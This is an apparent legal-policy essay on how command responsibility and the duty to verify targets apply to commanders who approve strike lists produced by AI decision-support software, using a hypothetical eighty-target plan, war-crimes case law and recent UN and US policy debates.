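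| ICC judges who confirmed the charges | Increased risk, for the duty to prevent only | Probably satisfied | No obstacle |
| Steiner | High probability that proper control would have prevented the crime | Probably not satisfied | Requires an earlier failure that meets the test |
| Ozaki | Reasonably foreseeable result of the failure | Uncertain | Requires an earlier failure that meets the test |
| Van den Wyngaert and Morrison | None | No obstacle | No obstacle |

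The last column matters if the commander supervised the staff properly before the strike but later covered up the officer's crime. Under Steiner's and Ozaki's approach, that commander would not be liable under Article 28 for the cover-up, because no earlier failure of control contributed to the crime. Van den Wyngaert and Morrison thought that requiring causation would exclude most failures to report crimes from Article 28, although the article expressly includes a duty to report them.

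Reporting the officer would not excuse an earlier failure to prevent the crime either. In a judgment reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, ICTY judges held that a commander who knew or had reason to know that a subordinate was about to commit a crime, and failed to prevent it, cannot make up for this by punishing the subordinate afterwards.

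## What a commander who does not check the plan knows or should know

To convict a commander of failing to prevent or punish crimes by staff, a prosecutor must prove both that the commander had effective control over the staff and that he or she knew of the crimes. Depending on the court, it can be enough that the commander had reason to know or should have known of them. A commander who approved 80 targets in 40 minutes can often say truthfully that he or she did not know of any crimes. Generals have used this defence since 1945, and judges have disagreed about how much it excuses.

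### Crimes that nobody reported to Yamashita

General Tomoyuki Yamashita led Japan's army group in the Philippines from October 1944 until the end of the war. His soldiers murdered and raped on a large scale, and in 1945 an American military commission convicted him of failing to control them. The United Nations War Crimes Commission noted that few if any reports of the atrocities had reached him.

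The military commission that tried Yamashita thought it absurd to treat a commander as a murderer because one of his soldiers commits a murder. But it said he may be criminally liable if such crimes are widespread and he makes no effective attempt to discover and control them. It is unclear from this whether the judges inferred that Yamashita must have known about the crimes or punished him for not finding out. The War Crimes Commission thought both readings possible and wrote that the law on the point needed "further elucidation".

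In the 2001 Čelebići judgment, the ICTY appeals judges preferred a narrower reading of Yamashita's conviction. His troops had committed atrocities for almost eleven months. On this reading, he was guilty because crimes on that scale gave him a reason to investigate, and he ignored that warning.

A single bombed clinic is not such a warning. The case would be more useful to a prosecutor if a commander's forces hit clinics week after week and the commander never asked why. Even then the situations would differ, because murder and rape are obviously crimes, whereas a series of bombed clinics may mean only that the target records are bad.

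### Reports the commander did not read

The defendants in the Hostages case received many reports. Subordinate units told Wilhelm List, the German commander for south-eastern Europe, that they were killing thousands of innocent people in reprisal for attacks by others. The judges found that he never called those responsible to account.

According to the judgment, which the United Nations War Crimes Commission reproduced, a general also cannot defend himself by pleading that he did not know what his reports contained. Officers write such reports for his benefit, so he is at fault if he does not read them. He must also ask for more information if a report is plainly inadequate. In its notes on the case, the Commission wrote, slightly more cautiously, that a commander will not *usually* be permitted to deny knowing what such reports contain. It applied the rule to any commander, not only to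 those who govern occupied territory.

But knowledge alone was not enough for guilt. The judges had no doubt that List's chief of staff, Foertsch, knew of unlawful killings, but they acquitted him because he had no command authority and they could not connect him to any act that would make him responsible.

In version B of the eighty-target plan, the test report is on the commander's desk. Under the Hostages rule, the commander could not plead ignorance of its contents by leaving it unopened. If a target card cites satellite imagery without giving a date, a prosecutor could also invoke the duty to ask for more information, arguing that the card is inadequate on its face and that the commander should have asked how old the imagery was.

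### The right to assume that subordinates act lawfully

Eight months after the Hostages judgment, the judges in the High Command case were more sympathetic to generals who had too much to supervise closely. They reasoned that modern war is decentralised and a high commander cannot follow every detail, so the commander may assume that "details entrusted to responsible subordinates will be legally executed", in the passage that the United Nations War Crimes Commission reproduces.

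A commander loses this protection by personally neglecting supervision to an extreme degree. The judges required "a wanton, immoral disregard of the action of his subordinates amounting to acquiescence". They thought a lower standard would go far beyond the basic principles of criminal law.

Prosecutors argued that the generals must have known about the murders of civilians by the Einsatzgruppen, mobile units that operated behind the German front, because the units had killed so many people in areas the generals controlled. The judges refused to presume this knowledge because many of the troops who had seen the killings were far from headquarters, the units also did ordinary police work against guerrillas, and the units' leaders had tried to hide the murders from the army. The judges therefore examined the evidence against each general separately, including when he had learned of the crimes.

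If judges would not presume that generals knew of mass murder in their own areas, a court is unlikely to presume that a commander knew about one dishonest staff officer. A 30-second look at a target card shows little interest in the card, but it is not necessarily "wanton" disregard, because the test concerns the conduct of subordinates. The charge would be more plausible if the commander had heard that analysts were ignoring the no-strike list and kept approving target lists at the same speed. The staff could then reasonably conclude that the commander did not mind.

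### Whether a commander may assume the same of software

No court appears to have decided whether this right to assume lawfulness covers a machine's output. The best argument that it does is that judges allowed commanders to rely on others because nobody can check everything, and armed forces use decision-support systems largely for the same reason.

The judges gave commanders the right to rely on "responsible subordinates" and assumed that these subordinates would do their work legally. A commander can fairly assume this of a staff officer, who can go to prison for carrying out an unlawful task. Software has no legal duties, so the commander cannot make the same assumption about it.

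A commander can still rely on software as armed forces rely on other equipment. Heller's example of a normally reliable cruise missile depends on the user having no reason to suspect a fault. That has to be judged on the evidence, not presumed in the commander's favour. Good performance in realistic tests justifies some trust in a system, but there is very little reason to trust an untested one.

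Under the right to assume lawfulness, the commander may also assume that the analysts, the validation board and the military lawyer who handle the system's output did their jobs, unless the commander knows that the board approves whatever the system produces.

### Information in the commander's possession

The statutes of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals used the words "had reason to know". In the Čelebići appeal, the judges rejected the prosecutors' argument that these words covered a superior who lacked information because of a serious failure to obtain it. They held that a superior is liable for failing to act on knowledge, and that neglecting to acquire it is not a separate offence. A commander who sets up no monitoring system may face military discipline but is not necessarily criminally liable.

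This was hard to reconcile with some cases from the 1940s, in which judges had written of a duty to know. The ICTY appeals judges found that the accused in these cases had each received some warning. List had received reports, and the industrialist Hermann Roechling had inspected his own plants, where he must have noticed the prisoners' uniforms. The appeals judges read the results fairly, but they played down the Hostages judges' blunt statement that a general who fails to obtain complete information cannot plead his own dereliction. They also relied on the drafting of Additional Protocol I, since the states that negotiated it had rejected a broad "should have known" test.

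Later judgments confirmed the ruling. Blaškić's trial judges had held that ignorance is no defence if it results from negligence, but the appeals judges corrected them in 2004, according to *Had reason to know standard*, an IRMCT collection of extracts from judgments. In Ignace Bagilishema's case, the Rwanda tribunal's appeals judges advised trial judges not to describe superior responsibility in terms of negligence at all.

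The superior must have some information, but it can be very general. The Čelebići judges gave the example of a commander who hears that some soldiers are violent or unstable, or have been drinking before a mission. That may be enough, even if nobody has mentioned a particular crime.

In version A, the commander had no such information and so had no reason to know of any crime, even if he or she never asked for a test of the software. This discourages commanders from ordering tests, because a test creates a report that a prosecutor can later use. The appeals judges did say that a court may presume knowledge if a superior had the means of finding out and deliberately refrained. That would cover a commander who cancelled a test for fear of the result, but not one who never thought of testing.

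### How alarming the information must be

Pavle Strugar's trial over the shelling of Dubrovnik produced the most detailed ruling on what a commander must know. Before the attack on Srđ began, he knew of a risk that his forces would shell the Old Town. The trial judges thought this risk was too small to make him responsible either for ordering the shelling or as a commander. They thought he had the knowledge required for command responsibility only once the attack was under way and he had notice of a "clear and strong risk". The shelling killed two people and injured two, and the trial judges sentenced him to eight years in prison, according to the ICTY's *Appeals Judgement Summary For Pavle Strugar* (2008).

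The appeals judges held that this test was too strict for command responsibility. It is enough that the superior has information alarming enough to put him on notice of a risk of crimes and to justify further inquiry. The full ICTY (2008) judgment lists what Strugar knew before the attack:

- The attack he had ordered would involve some shelling of the wider city.
- His forces had shelled the Old Town without authorisation in October and November 1991.
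- Forces involved in the November shelling were taking part again. They included a unit that had probably joined in, under the same commander and with substantial artillery.
- Existing orders not to shell the Old Town had failed to prevent this.
- Nobody had faced any consequences for it.

The trial judges had doubted that further investigation before the attack would have helped Strugar. The appeals judges answered that he could at least have found out whether his subordinates understood their orders and were inclined to obey them.

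So the risk he knew of was too small for ordering but large enough for command responsibility. This would help a prosecutor in version B, because a one-in-ten doubt about target 47 is probably too small for a charge of ordering but might well justify further inquiry.

Strugar knew that particular soldiers had committed a crime, disobeyed orders and gone unpunished. The test report in version B is hard to treat the same way because it raises doubts about software and old records and contains nothing about how anyone on the staff behaves.

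### Whether an unread plan counts

The Čelebići judges held that the information need only have been provided or made available to the superior, who need not have "actually acquainted himself" with it. This matches the Hostages rule. All 80 target cards and the test report therefore count as information in the commander's possession, whether or not the commander read them. On a charge of ordering, by contrast, a prosecutor would have to show what the commander was aware of.

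This rule matters only if the document contained something that would have alerted the commander to a problem, so it achieves little for target 47. The card describes a barracks, and a court that treated the commander as having read every word would conclude only that he or she knew the list included a barracks.

Suppose the card gave the record's age near the bottom and warned that nobody had compared the record with recent images. A commander who signed without reading the card would then possess that warning as well. It would still warn only of a possible mistake, but one about this particular building.

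It is less clear what counts as "available". A modern targeting system may give a commander access to millions of records. If all of them counted as information in the commander's possession, the commander would have to search them constantly, which would in effect restore the duty to find out. A sensible limit would include whatever someone sent to the commander or attached to the plan, and exclude what the commander could have found only by searching. It would therefore exclude an analyst's note in a separate system, like the one the American military reportedly missed before the Minab strike.

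The time available also matters. The judges wanted courts to consider the superior's situation at the time, so a court might excuse a commander who missed a warning on card 71 of a plan that arrived during an enemy attack, but it would have less reason to excuse one who chose to allow 40 minutes for the whole list.

### Eight expected errors

At version B's error rate of one in ten, about eight of the 80 entries should be wrong, and the commander can be practically certain that at least one is. The table compares this with lower error rates, assuming that errors are independent:

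| Error rate | Expected errors among 80 targets | Chance of at least one error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 per cent | 8 | 99.98 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 4 | 98 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 0.8 | 55 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.08 | 8 per cent |

At an error rate of 1 per cent, the list is slightly more likely than not to contain an error, so even a much better system would produce a list with a mistake in it about every second day.

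Errors are often not independent, because they can have a common cause, such as one outdated database that supplied a whole group of entries. Suppose the 80 targets come in eight groups of ten, and each group has a one-in-ten chance of being entirely wrong and is otherwise entirely right. The expected number of errors is still eight, but the chance that the list contains no errors rises from 0.02 per cent, the figure for independent errors, to 43 per cent (0.9 to the power of 8). A prosecutor who wants to prove near-certainty therefore needs to know how the errors arise as well as how common they are.

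The near-certainty of error matters less for command responsibility than for ordering. Since the Strugar appeal, the prosecutor has to prove only a risk that justified further inquiry. Eight expected errors in a list of buildings to bomb would justify an inquiry even if the errors came in clusters. Version B would therefore be an easy case if command responsibility covered errors.

### Why errors are not crimes

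The test report is evidence of bad data, whereas command responsibility requires information about crimes by people.

The case of Milorad Krnojelac, who ran a Bosnian Serb prison, is the closest authority. The appeals judges ruled, in extracts collected by the IRMCT, that information about beatings is not necessarily information about torture. Torture is a beating, or other severe mistreatment, for a prohibited purpose such as punishment. A superior can be responsible for torture only if the information alerted him to the risk that guards were beating prisoners for such a purpose. Later, in Karemera and Ngirumpatse, the appeals judges cited this ruling as an example of a wider approach, under which a commander is responsible only if he had reason to know the facts that made the conduct criminal.

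Bombing the wrong building is not in itself a war crime, much as a beating is not in itself torture. It becomes one if someone meant to hit a protected place or, in courts that accept recklessness, knowingly took the risk of hitting one. Knowing that the software makes mistakes does not alert a commander that anyone has done either. In Bagilishema, the judges likewise distinguished information about the general situation from information that subordinates might commit crimes.

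A high error rate may even make a crime harder to spot. A commander who has just read that one entry in ten is wrong may assume that a clinic on the list is a mistake and strike it out without suspecting anyone, whereas one who trusted the system completely would have more reason to ask who put it there.

This would change if the AI system counted as a subordinate and its errors as the underlying crimes. Buchan and Tsagourias would count them that way, so they would treat technical reports about the system as notice of coming violations. Under existing law, the prosecutor needs a fact about people in addition to these reports.

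### What would connect the report to a crime

The clearest further evidence that the commander should have known would be a message telling the commander that an officer had recognised protected sites and sent them forward anyway. The message would not have to mention target 47, and it would count even if the commander had not opened it.

An earlier incident could also give a commander reason to know about new crimes. Amir Kubura, a Bosnian army officer, had not punished subordinates who plundered one area in June 1993. The ICTY judges held that this did not automatically give him reason to know that they would plunder again, but that orders he received on 4 November 1993 were sufficiently alarming to require an inquiry. The judges thought subordinates were likely to understand a failure to punish as acceptance, which increases the risk of new crimes. Suppose, similarly, that an investigation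 found that analysts knowingly overrode the no-strike list last month, and the commander did nothing. A new complaint about the same analysts would probably require the commander to inquire.

A pattern in the errors might also be enough. Suppose five analysts each prepared 16 of the 80 targets, and all eight wrong entries came from one of them. If the errors were random, the chance of this would be about 1 in 450,000. The commander would then have information about a particular person and a reason to ask about the errors, even though the analyst might be innocent, perhaps because he or she had the district with the oldest records.

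The smallest addition to version B would be that the analysts had also read the test report. If they knew the error rate and had a way to check the entries but passed them on anyway, some analysts might have been reckless. Where recklessness is enough for the underlying crime, as it was at the ICTY for attacks on civilians, the commander would then have information pointing to possible crimes by subordinates. A prosecutor would still have to show that a particular analyst had accepted the risk of hitting a site such as a clinic. At the ICC, where recklessness is generally not enough, the same fact would help the prosecution much less.

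The commander's position also changes after the strike. Command responsibility covers crimes that subordinates have already committed. ICC judges read Article 28 this way in 2009, although its wording for military commanders mentions only crimes that forces "were committing or about to commit". Learning that target 47 was a clinic gives the commander a specific event that needs explaining, and so may give them a reason to question staff they had no reason to suspect before the strike. Most such strikes may be honest mistakes, but finding out whether anyone knew the target was a clinic would take little more than asking who had handled the file.

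### "Should have known" at the International Criminal Court

When the ICC (2009) judges confirmed the charges against Bemba, they described "should have known" as a form of negligence. In their view, it places "more of an active duty" on superiors, who must take the necessary measures to learn what their troops are doing and must inquire even if they have no information about a crime. The Čelebići judges had refused to recognise this duty.

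The drafting history supports them. According to Amnesty International's *Amicus Curiae Observations on Superior Responsibility* (2009), a brief to the same judges, early drafts of the Rome Statute applied "should have known" to every superior. The American delegation proposed limiting it to military commanders. Its representative accepted that this was a negligence standard, which was unusual in criminal law, but thought it justified because a commander is in charge of "an inherently lethal force". Many states supported the proposal, and none disputed that the standard was negligence.

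Amnesty International also supported the stricter "should have known" test for a practical reason. That test gives commanders an incentive to make sure information reaches them, while the older test, based on notice, assumes that it will. This incentive answers the objection that the older test rewards commanders who deliberately avoid being informed.

In the 2009 decision, the ICC judges defined the test by quoting a passage from Blaškić's trial judgment that the appeals judges in his case had rejected five years earlier. A commentary in International Justice Monitor called this a serious error of method. It weakens the decision less than it seems to, because the appeals judges had rejected the passage as a reading of "had reason to know", and the ICC judges acknowledged that they were interpreting a different standard. However, the ICC judges did not settle how large the difference was,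 and they added that the older tribunals' criteria could still be useful.

No conviction at the Court appears to have rested on "should have known". In 2016 the trial judges convicted Bemba because they found that he actually knew of the crimes. A speaker at the appeal hearing said the judges had thought it "unnecessary" to use the lower standard (ICC transcript, 2018). The appeals judges then acquitted him. In September 2026 the Court convicted Mahamat Said Abdel Kani, a former rebel commander who had run a prison in Bangui, of torture and persecution. *ICC convicts former Central African Republic militia commander of torture* (ABC News, 2026) does not connect that verdict with the "should have known" standard.

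Prosecutors would also have to raise the "should have known" test early. The speaker at the appeal hearing argued that switching Bemba's case to this lower standard after almost ten years of litigation would be unfair. A separate opinion that the ICC published with the appeal judgment also has a section headed "Known and should have known are fundamentally different". A prosecutor who charged a commander only with actual knowledge of a staff officer's crime might not be able to argue negligence instead at the end of the trial.

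The law does not settle how careless a commander must be to be convicted. Amnesty International thought a commander who had set up an effective reporting system and still did not learn of the crimes should be acquitted, but it declined to propose detailed criteria. The High Command judges required something close to acquiescence. If ICC judges measured negligence that way, they would convict few commanders under the "should have known" standard for mere haste.

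### Version B under the three tests

In version B, all three tests lead to an acquittal under command responsibility, because no subordinate committed a crime that the commander could have known about. To compare the tests, suppose that the staff officer from version C also worked on this list and sent target 47 forward knowing it was a clinic, and that the prosecutor has proved this was a crime.

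The test report would probably not give the commander reason to know of the officer's crime, since nothing in it points to dishonesty. Under "should have known", however, the report makes it unreasonable to release the list without any check, and a comparison with recent images might have exposed the clinic and led to the officer. The commander would then have been negligent in failing to discover the crime, even though the report concerned only mistakes. The defence would answer that the duty to learn about the conduct of troops is separate from any duty to check data. The prosecutor's case would be stronger if staff also had no way to report concerns about a colleague, because that failure directly concerns the supervision of people.

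A civilian superior is responsible only if he knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. The test report does not clearly indicate any crime, so the civilian would be acquitted. This standard would not apply to every civilian official, because Article 28 holds anyone who effectively acts as a military commander to the military standard. But it could protect people close to the decision, including Netanyahu and Gallant, whom the ICC's judges described as civilian superiors.

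The table shows how the likely result changes with the information the superior has. It assumes that the officer's crime and all the other elements are proved.

| What the superior has | Had reason to know | Should have known | Civilian superior under the Rome Statute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No information, and no system for reporting concerns | Not guilty | Uncertain | Not guilty |
| The test report | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty | Not guilty |
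| An unread message that the officer is sending protected sites forward | Guilty | Guilty | Probably not guilty |
| The same message, read and ignored | Guilty | Guilty | Probably guilty |

The law treats military commanders and civilians most differently when they leave a message unread. The commander still possesses the information, but a civilian can hardly have consciously disregarded a message he or she never read, unless the prosecutor can prove that the civilian guessed what it said and left it unopened for that reason.

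## What command responsibility implies for human oversight

After something has gone wrong, courts ask what control commanders had, what they knew and what measures they took. Armed forces can ask the same questions about an approval process before they use it. Miller (2021), a US Army lawyer, bases a standard for human oversight of autonomous weapons on this idea in *Command Responsibility*.

### Miller's model

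"Meaningful human control" is the usual phrase for the human involvement that states should preserve when they use autonomous weapons. It is popular partly because nobody has settled what it means. One government may take it to mean direct human control of every shot, while another may take it to mean making sure weapons carry out a commander's intent. American diplomats have complained that the phrase "obscures rather than clarifies" the real difficulties.

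Miller defines it as the control a commander needs in order to command responsibly. Commanders have never controlled every pull of a trigger, but they are responsible for the operation as a whole. In his model, the design of an autonomous weapon must allow commanders to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and explain this to their forces;
- limit at least where and when it operates;
- investigate effectively if it does something unexpected.

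He illustrates this with a weapon that hunts tanks and, in tests, produces slightly more false alarms than a human would. The commander could confine it to stretches of road far from towns, use it only when civilian traffic is light and set up roadblocks. Closer to a town, the commander might also need no-fire areas around hospitals, or a human supervisor for each engagement. The amount of control needed therefore depends on the error rate and on how many civilians are nearby.

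Miller excludes systems that need human permission before each attack, because they are already common and he does not count them as autonomous, and this leaves out decision-support systems. But a person who approves plans without examining them may decide very little, so there is a good case for extending his model to these systems. Its limits on time and place would become limits on what the software may propose. For example, a commander might accept proposals to attack artillery positions in open country, but not town buildings labelled from an old database.

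Command responsibility is an incomplete model for human oversight because it is a doctrine about whom to punish. A commander who lacked effective control is usually acquitted, and the doctrine does not itself forbid a state from adopting a process that nobody controls. The duty to keep control has to come mainly from other rules, such as the duty to take precautions in attack and commanders' duty to supervise their forces.

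Miller also goes further than the orthodox view in thinking that a commander who keeps using a faulty guided bomb without investigating it could be criminally liable. Under command responsibility, a prosecutor would still need to prove that a subordinate committed a crime. Miller adds that a failure can be unforeseeable only the first time. That is true of a fault that repeats, but software can fail in a new way when it receives new data.

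### The duty to verify targets

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I covers much of what command responsibility cannot. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives and are neither civilian nor specially protected, as clinics are. The duty binds both the staff who prepare a target list and the commander who approves it. Because it applies to the attack, it holds whether a person or a program proposed the target. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but Miller cites the American law of war manual for the same duty.

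"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones, so the law sets no minimum time for review. An air defence crew facing what looks like an incoming missile may have time for only one check, while a commander with a list of buildings to strike can usually wait an hour.

If a commander has 80 targets and too few analysts to check them all, the better view is that the commander can choose to shorten the list. If the staff can check only 40 buildings before morning, it is feasible to attack those 40 and hold the rest. Lawyers could disagree about this, because the state would argue that feasibility depends on the staff available that night.

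The duty to verify applies to each target actually attacked, so a system's record of being right 99 times in 100 does not satisfy it on its own. A commander may reasonably give more weight to a reliable source, but if a recent satellite image of the target is available, somebody should look at it.

Article 57 also requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. That duty would be very hard to meet if nobody could recall the aircraft after the commander signed the plan.

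### Legal duties and policy choices

The table lists the oversight requirement that follows from each element of command responsibility, and separates legal obligations from choices left to armed forces.

| Element | Requirement | Legal duty | Policy choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effective control | The approver can refuse any target and has time to examine it | Make the checks that are feasible before the attack | Minimum review times, limits on the length of a list, the approver's rank |
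| Knowledge | Error rates and warnings reach the approver | Verify targets and, at the ICC, probably also find out about subordinates' crimes | Random sampling, the layout of target cards, the amount of training |
| Measures | Somebody can halt strikes, investigate and correct faults | Cancel attacks on targets that turn out to be protected, and prevent, punish or report subordinates' crimes | Detailed logs, routine inquiries into errors when nobody suspects a crime |

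Some of the policy choices are close to legal duties. Although no treaty requires a commander to investigate a software error that involved no crime, a commander who does not know why the system listed a clinic cannot properly verify the system's next list. The duty to verify therefore requires some inquiry, though it does not determine who should conduct the inquiry or how thorough it must be.

Investigators must also be able to reconstruct what the system did. Miller thinks commanders would have to severely restrict a weapon or stop using it if humans could not review its AI's reasoning. A decision-support system can often meet a more modest standard. To explain the mistake about target 47, investigators need to see which record the label came from, how old that record was and who last changed it, but they do not need a full account of the model's inner workings.

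### Dorsey's argument about proportionality

Even with better records, which can show that a building is a clinic, a commander still has to judge whether an attack on a real military target would be proportionate. That means weighing expected harm to civilians against military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Lawyers judge the decision by the standard of the reasonable military commander, asking what a trained and competent commander, acting in good faith on the information available at the time, would have decided.

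Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that decision-support systems can erode the judgement this standard depends on, even if a human approves every strike. She begins with an older practice, the "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", which several armed forces, including the American, have used. This is a number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may need no approval from a higher level. It determines who must approve a strike, but officers can come to treat it as the test of whether the strike is lawful.

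Software can quickly estimate the number of deaths for every target. A commander who first sees an estimate of three deaths may keep his or her own estimate close to three even when new information suggests a different figure, which psychologists call anchoring. Dorsey also expects commanders who keep accepting the system's estimates to lose practice in making their own.

Parts of this argument are too strong. A system that attaches a confidence level to each target represents uncertainty, even if badly, so Dorsey goes too far when she writes that algorithmic systems cannot deal with ambiguity. She accepts that these systems can also help to protect civilians. A casualty estimate can alert a commander to harm he or she would otherwise have missed, and it makes it harder to plead ignorance afterwards. Her evidence about lost skill comes mostly from research outside the armed forces.

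To judge whether a strike is proportionate, a commander must weigh the expected civilian deaths against the military advantage they expect from the strike. An estimate of three deaths covers only the first part. A commander who approves every strike below a set number of deaths may never have made the comparison. The strike may still be lawful, since a careful commander might also have approved it, but being below the threshold does not show that it is.

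For a commander to oversee proportionality, the card should therefore add to its number a written description of the expected advantage and a list of the assumptions behind the casualty estimate, such as how many people are in the building at night. For difficult targets, the commander could write down a provisional view before seeing the system's recommendation. No treaty requires this, but the experiments on human checking give some reason to try it, because the experts who did best had made their own estimates first.

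### Control exercised before the attack

Some writers think the focus on final approval is misplaced. The Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* points out that the law of armed conflict does not explicitly require human control. It requires weapons and methods to comply with the rules, and people can build in control while designing and testing a system. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, examines whether humans could authorise a system's future actions through a kind of contract, for operations that move too fast or too slowly for a decision at the time.

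Controls of this kind can work better than review by a tired person. A test over thousands of cases can reveal a pattern of errors that nobody would notice in one list. An advance rule might also have protected the clinic better than the commander's 30-second review did, such as one barring any building from the list if its record is more than a year old and nobody has compared it with a recent image. Where there is no time for individual review, as in some air defence, advance control may be the only feasible kind.

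Testing gives a system's overall error rate, but the duty to verify applies to the particular building being attacked. When the target is fixed and an image is available, good test results are a poor reason to skip checking it. Limits set in advance also work only against errors that somebody foresaw. Testing and limits should therefore reduce the number of mistakes that reach the reviewer, but they should not replace review when the attack can wait.

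Control in advance also makes guilt harder to prove, because the further ahead a commander authorises attacks, the less he or she knows about any one of them. A state that relies on such control should at least record who accepted the remaining risk.

### "Meaningful human command"

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) object to the word "control" because they think it assumes machines with little autonomy and humans who manage every detail. They draw on Australian doctrine, in which command means holding responsibility, authority and accountability, making decisions and leading. Control is narrower and concerns how others carry out orders.

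As an alternative, Hepworth and colleagues propose adapting mission command to forces that include AI systems, whose role they see shifting from tools to teammates. Under mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army and is now NATO's overall philosophy of command, the leader sets the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome, and trusts subordinates to choose the means.

This is a realistic picture of a general's work. It also requires a commander to decide how much risk is acceptable. In version B of the eighty-target plan, nothing indicates that anyone decided whether an error rate of one in ten was acceptable.

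A commander who trusts a captain relies partly on the captain's own legal duties, and software has none. Hepworth and colleagues see some of this problem, since they answer "Yes and No" to whether a machine can satisfy several of the principles of mission command. A commander can delegate the checking of targets to analysts who know the law and can refuse to pass a target on. Giving that task to the program that proposed the targets would remove the independent check.

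Replacing "control" with "command" also leaves the criminal law where it was. A court would still ask about effective control.

### Reviewers who cannot prevent harm

Adding a human reviewer who has no real power can make matters worse. A Just Security article warns that interfaces that hide uncertainty or limit the power to override make human intervention "more symbolic than substantive". The reviewer's signature then mainly gives investigators a name, making the reviewer the scapegoat that Bo feared.

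Filler warns that confidence scores and layers of validation can also work as "a kind of moral car wash" for senior leaders, who come to feel that the violence was technically authorised and not their own. The officer who approves a plan may then take the blame for a pace that someone more senior set.

A court might well acquit such a reviewer for lack of control or knowledge. If the senior officer who designed the process can't be held liable either, nobody is held responsible for the strike. Armed forces could reduce this problem by requiring two signatures. The approver would sign for the targets, and the officer who sets the team's workload and staffing would sign for those decisions. Reviewers should also be able to refuse a target without justifying the delay to the person who wants the strike.

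### What current rules cover

The main American policy on human judgement in weapons is Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The January 2023 version appears to be the current one. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, but not separate software that only recommends targets. Like the 2012 version, it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

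That could change, because on 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to be public. US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations as well as by autonomous weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, would treat target-selection software as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the existing definitions instead.

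In June, US Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

The United Nations talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons. The *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from the treaty's expert group, the CCW GGE on LAWS, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair later moved this phrase from the part about existing law to the part about duties specific to autonomous weapons. A state could now more easily argue that the phrase describes a new policy rather than control that the law already requires.

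The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told delegates, according to a United Nations transcript. Greece preferred the original wording but accepted the new phrase, "control and human judgment", because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, United Nations records show. Turkey said for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control, according to another United Nations transcript.

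A review conference in November had to decide what to do next. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority had backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The states instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. Løvold supports a treaty and is scathing about this result, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reported that the agreement left open whether future measures would be binding.

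Even a strong treaty from these talks might not have covered the eighty-target plan. Dorsey points out that the talks have dealt only with lethal autonomous weapons, and she wants states to broaden the discussion. The group's November 2024 draft described such a weapon as one that can select and engage a target without human intervention. Software that lists targets for a person to approve falls outside that description, even if the person gives the list little thought before signing.

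The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has the broadest position. Three days before the conference reached its decision, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. On decision-support systems, Dorsey cites a 2024 article from the ICRC's law and policy blog, which says these systems can give valuable input on whether a target is lawful but should never replace human judgement in decisions the law requires.

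| Rule or position | Legal force | Decision-support systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 | Binds the states that have joined the Protocol | Covered, because the duty applies to any attack |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binds the US Department of Defense | Not covered if the software only recommends and is not part of a weapon system |
| UN expert group's 2026 report | Not binding | Not covered |
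| Red Cross position | Not binding | Covered by the 2024 article, separately from autonomous weapons |

### Redesigning the eighty-target approval

Article 57 is the only binding international rule in the table, and it leaves the details to armed forces. Suppose a commander wanted an approval process for the 80 targets that met the requirements of control, knowledge and measures. Armed forces do not appear to publish how long approval checks take, so the times below are assumptions. So is the number of entries that carry a warning, such as an old record or a nearby protected site, which is set at 20 of the 80.

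| Step | Time | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An analyst who did not nominate the target compares each label with recent images and the no-strike list | 80 × 30 minutes | 40 |
| A second analyst investigates each entry with a warning | 20 × 2 hours | 40 |
| A separate team researches a random sample from scratch, without seeing the software's answer | 8 × 3 hours | 24 |
| A military lawyer reviews each target | 80 × 10 minutes | 13.3 |
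| Staff record the reasons for each decision | 80 × 3 minutes | 4 |
| The commander reviews 60 ordinary targets and 20 with warnings | 60 × 3 minutes and 20 × 10 minutes | 6.3 |
| Total | | 127.7 |

The total is about 1.6 hours per target, so the whole list would take 16 people an eight-hour shift. The commander's share rises from 40 minutes to a little over six hours, so the commander might split the list with another officer authorized to approve strikes.

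At version B's error rate, the software's list should contain about eight mistakes. If the checks catch four out of five, 1.6 should remain, and the process will have taken about 20 hours for each wrong entry it removed. Assuming that errors are independent, there is still about an 80 per cent chance that at least one mistake remains. No realistic review would give the commander an error-free list, and the law requires only what is feasible.

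The random sample adds little to that protection, since it has only a one-in-ten chance of including target 47. It is meant to measure how many errors get past the other checks. If the team samples eight targets a day for ten days and finds no mistakes, the commander can be 95 per cent confident that the remaining error rate is below 4 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 per cent would take about 300 sampled targets without a mistake, or 38 days, and the team would have to restart the count after a major change to the software or its data. If the team does find a mistake, the commander should hold every entry that came from the same source.

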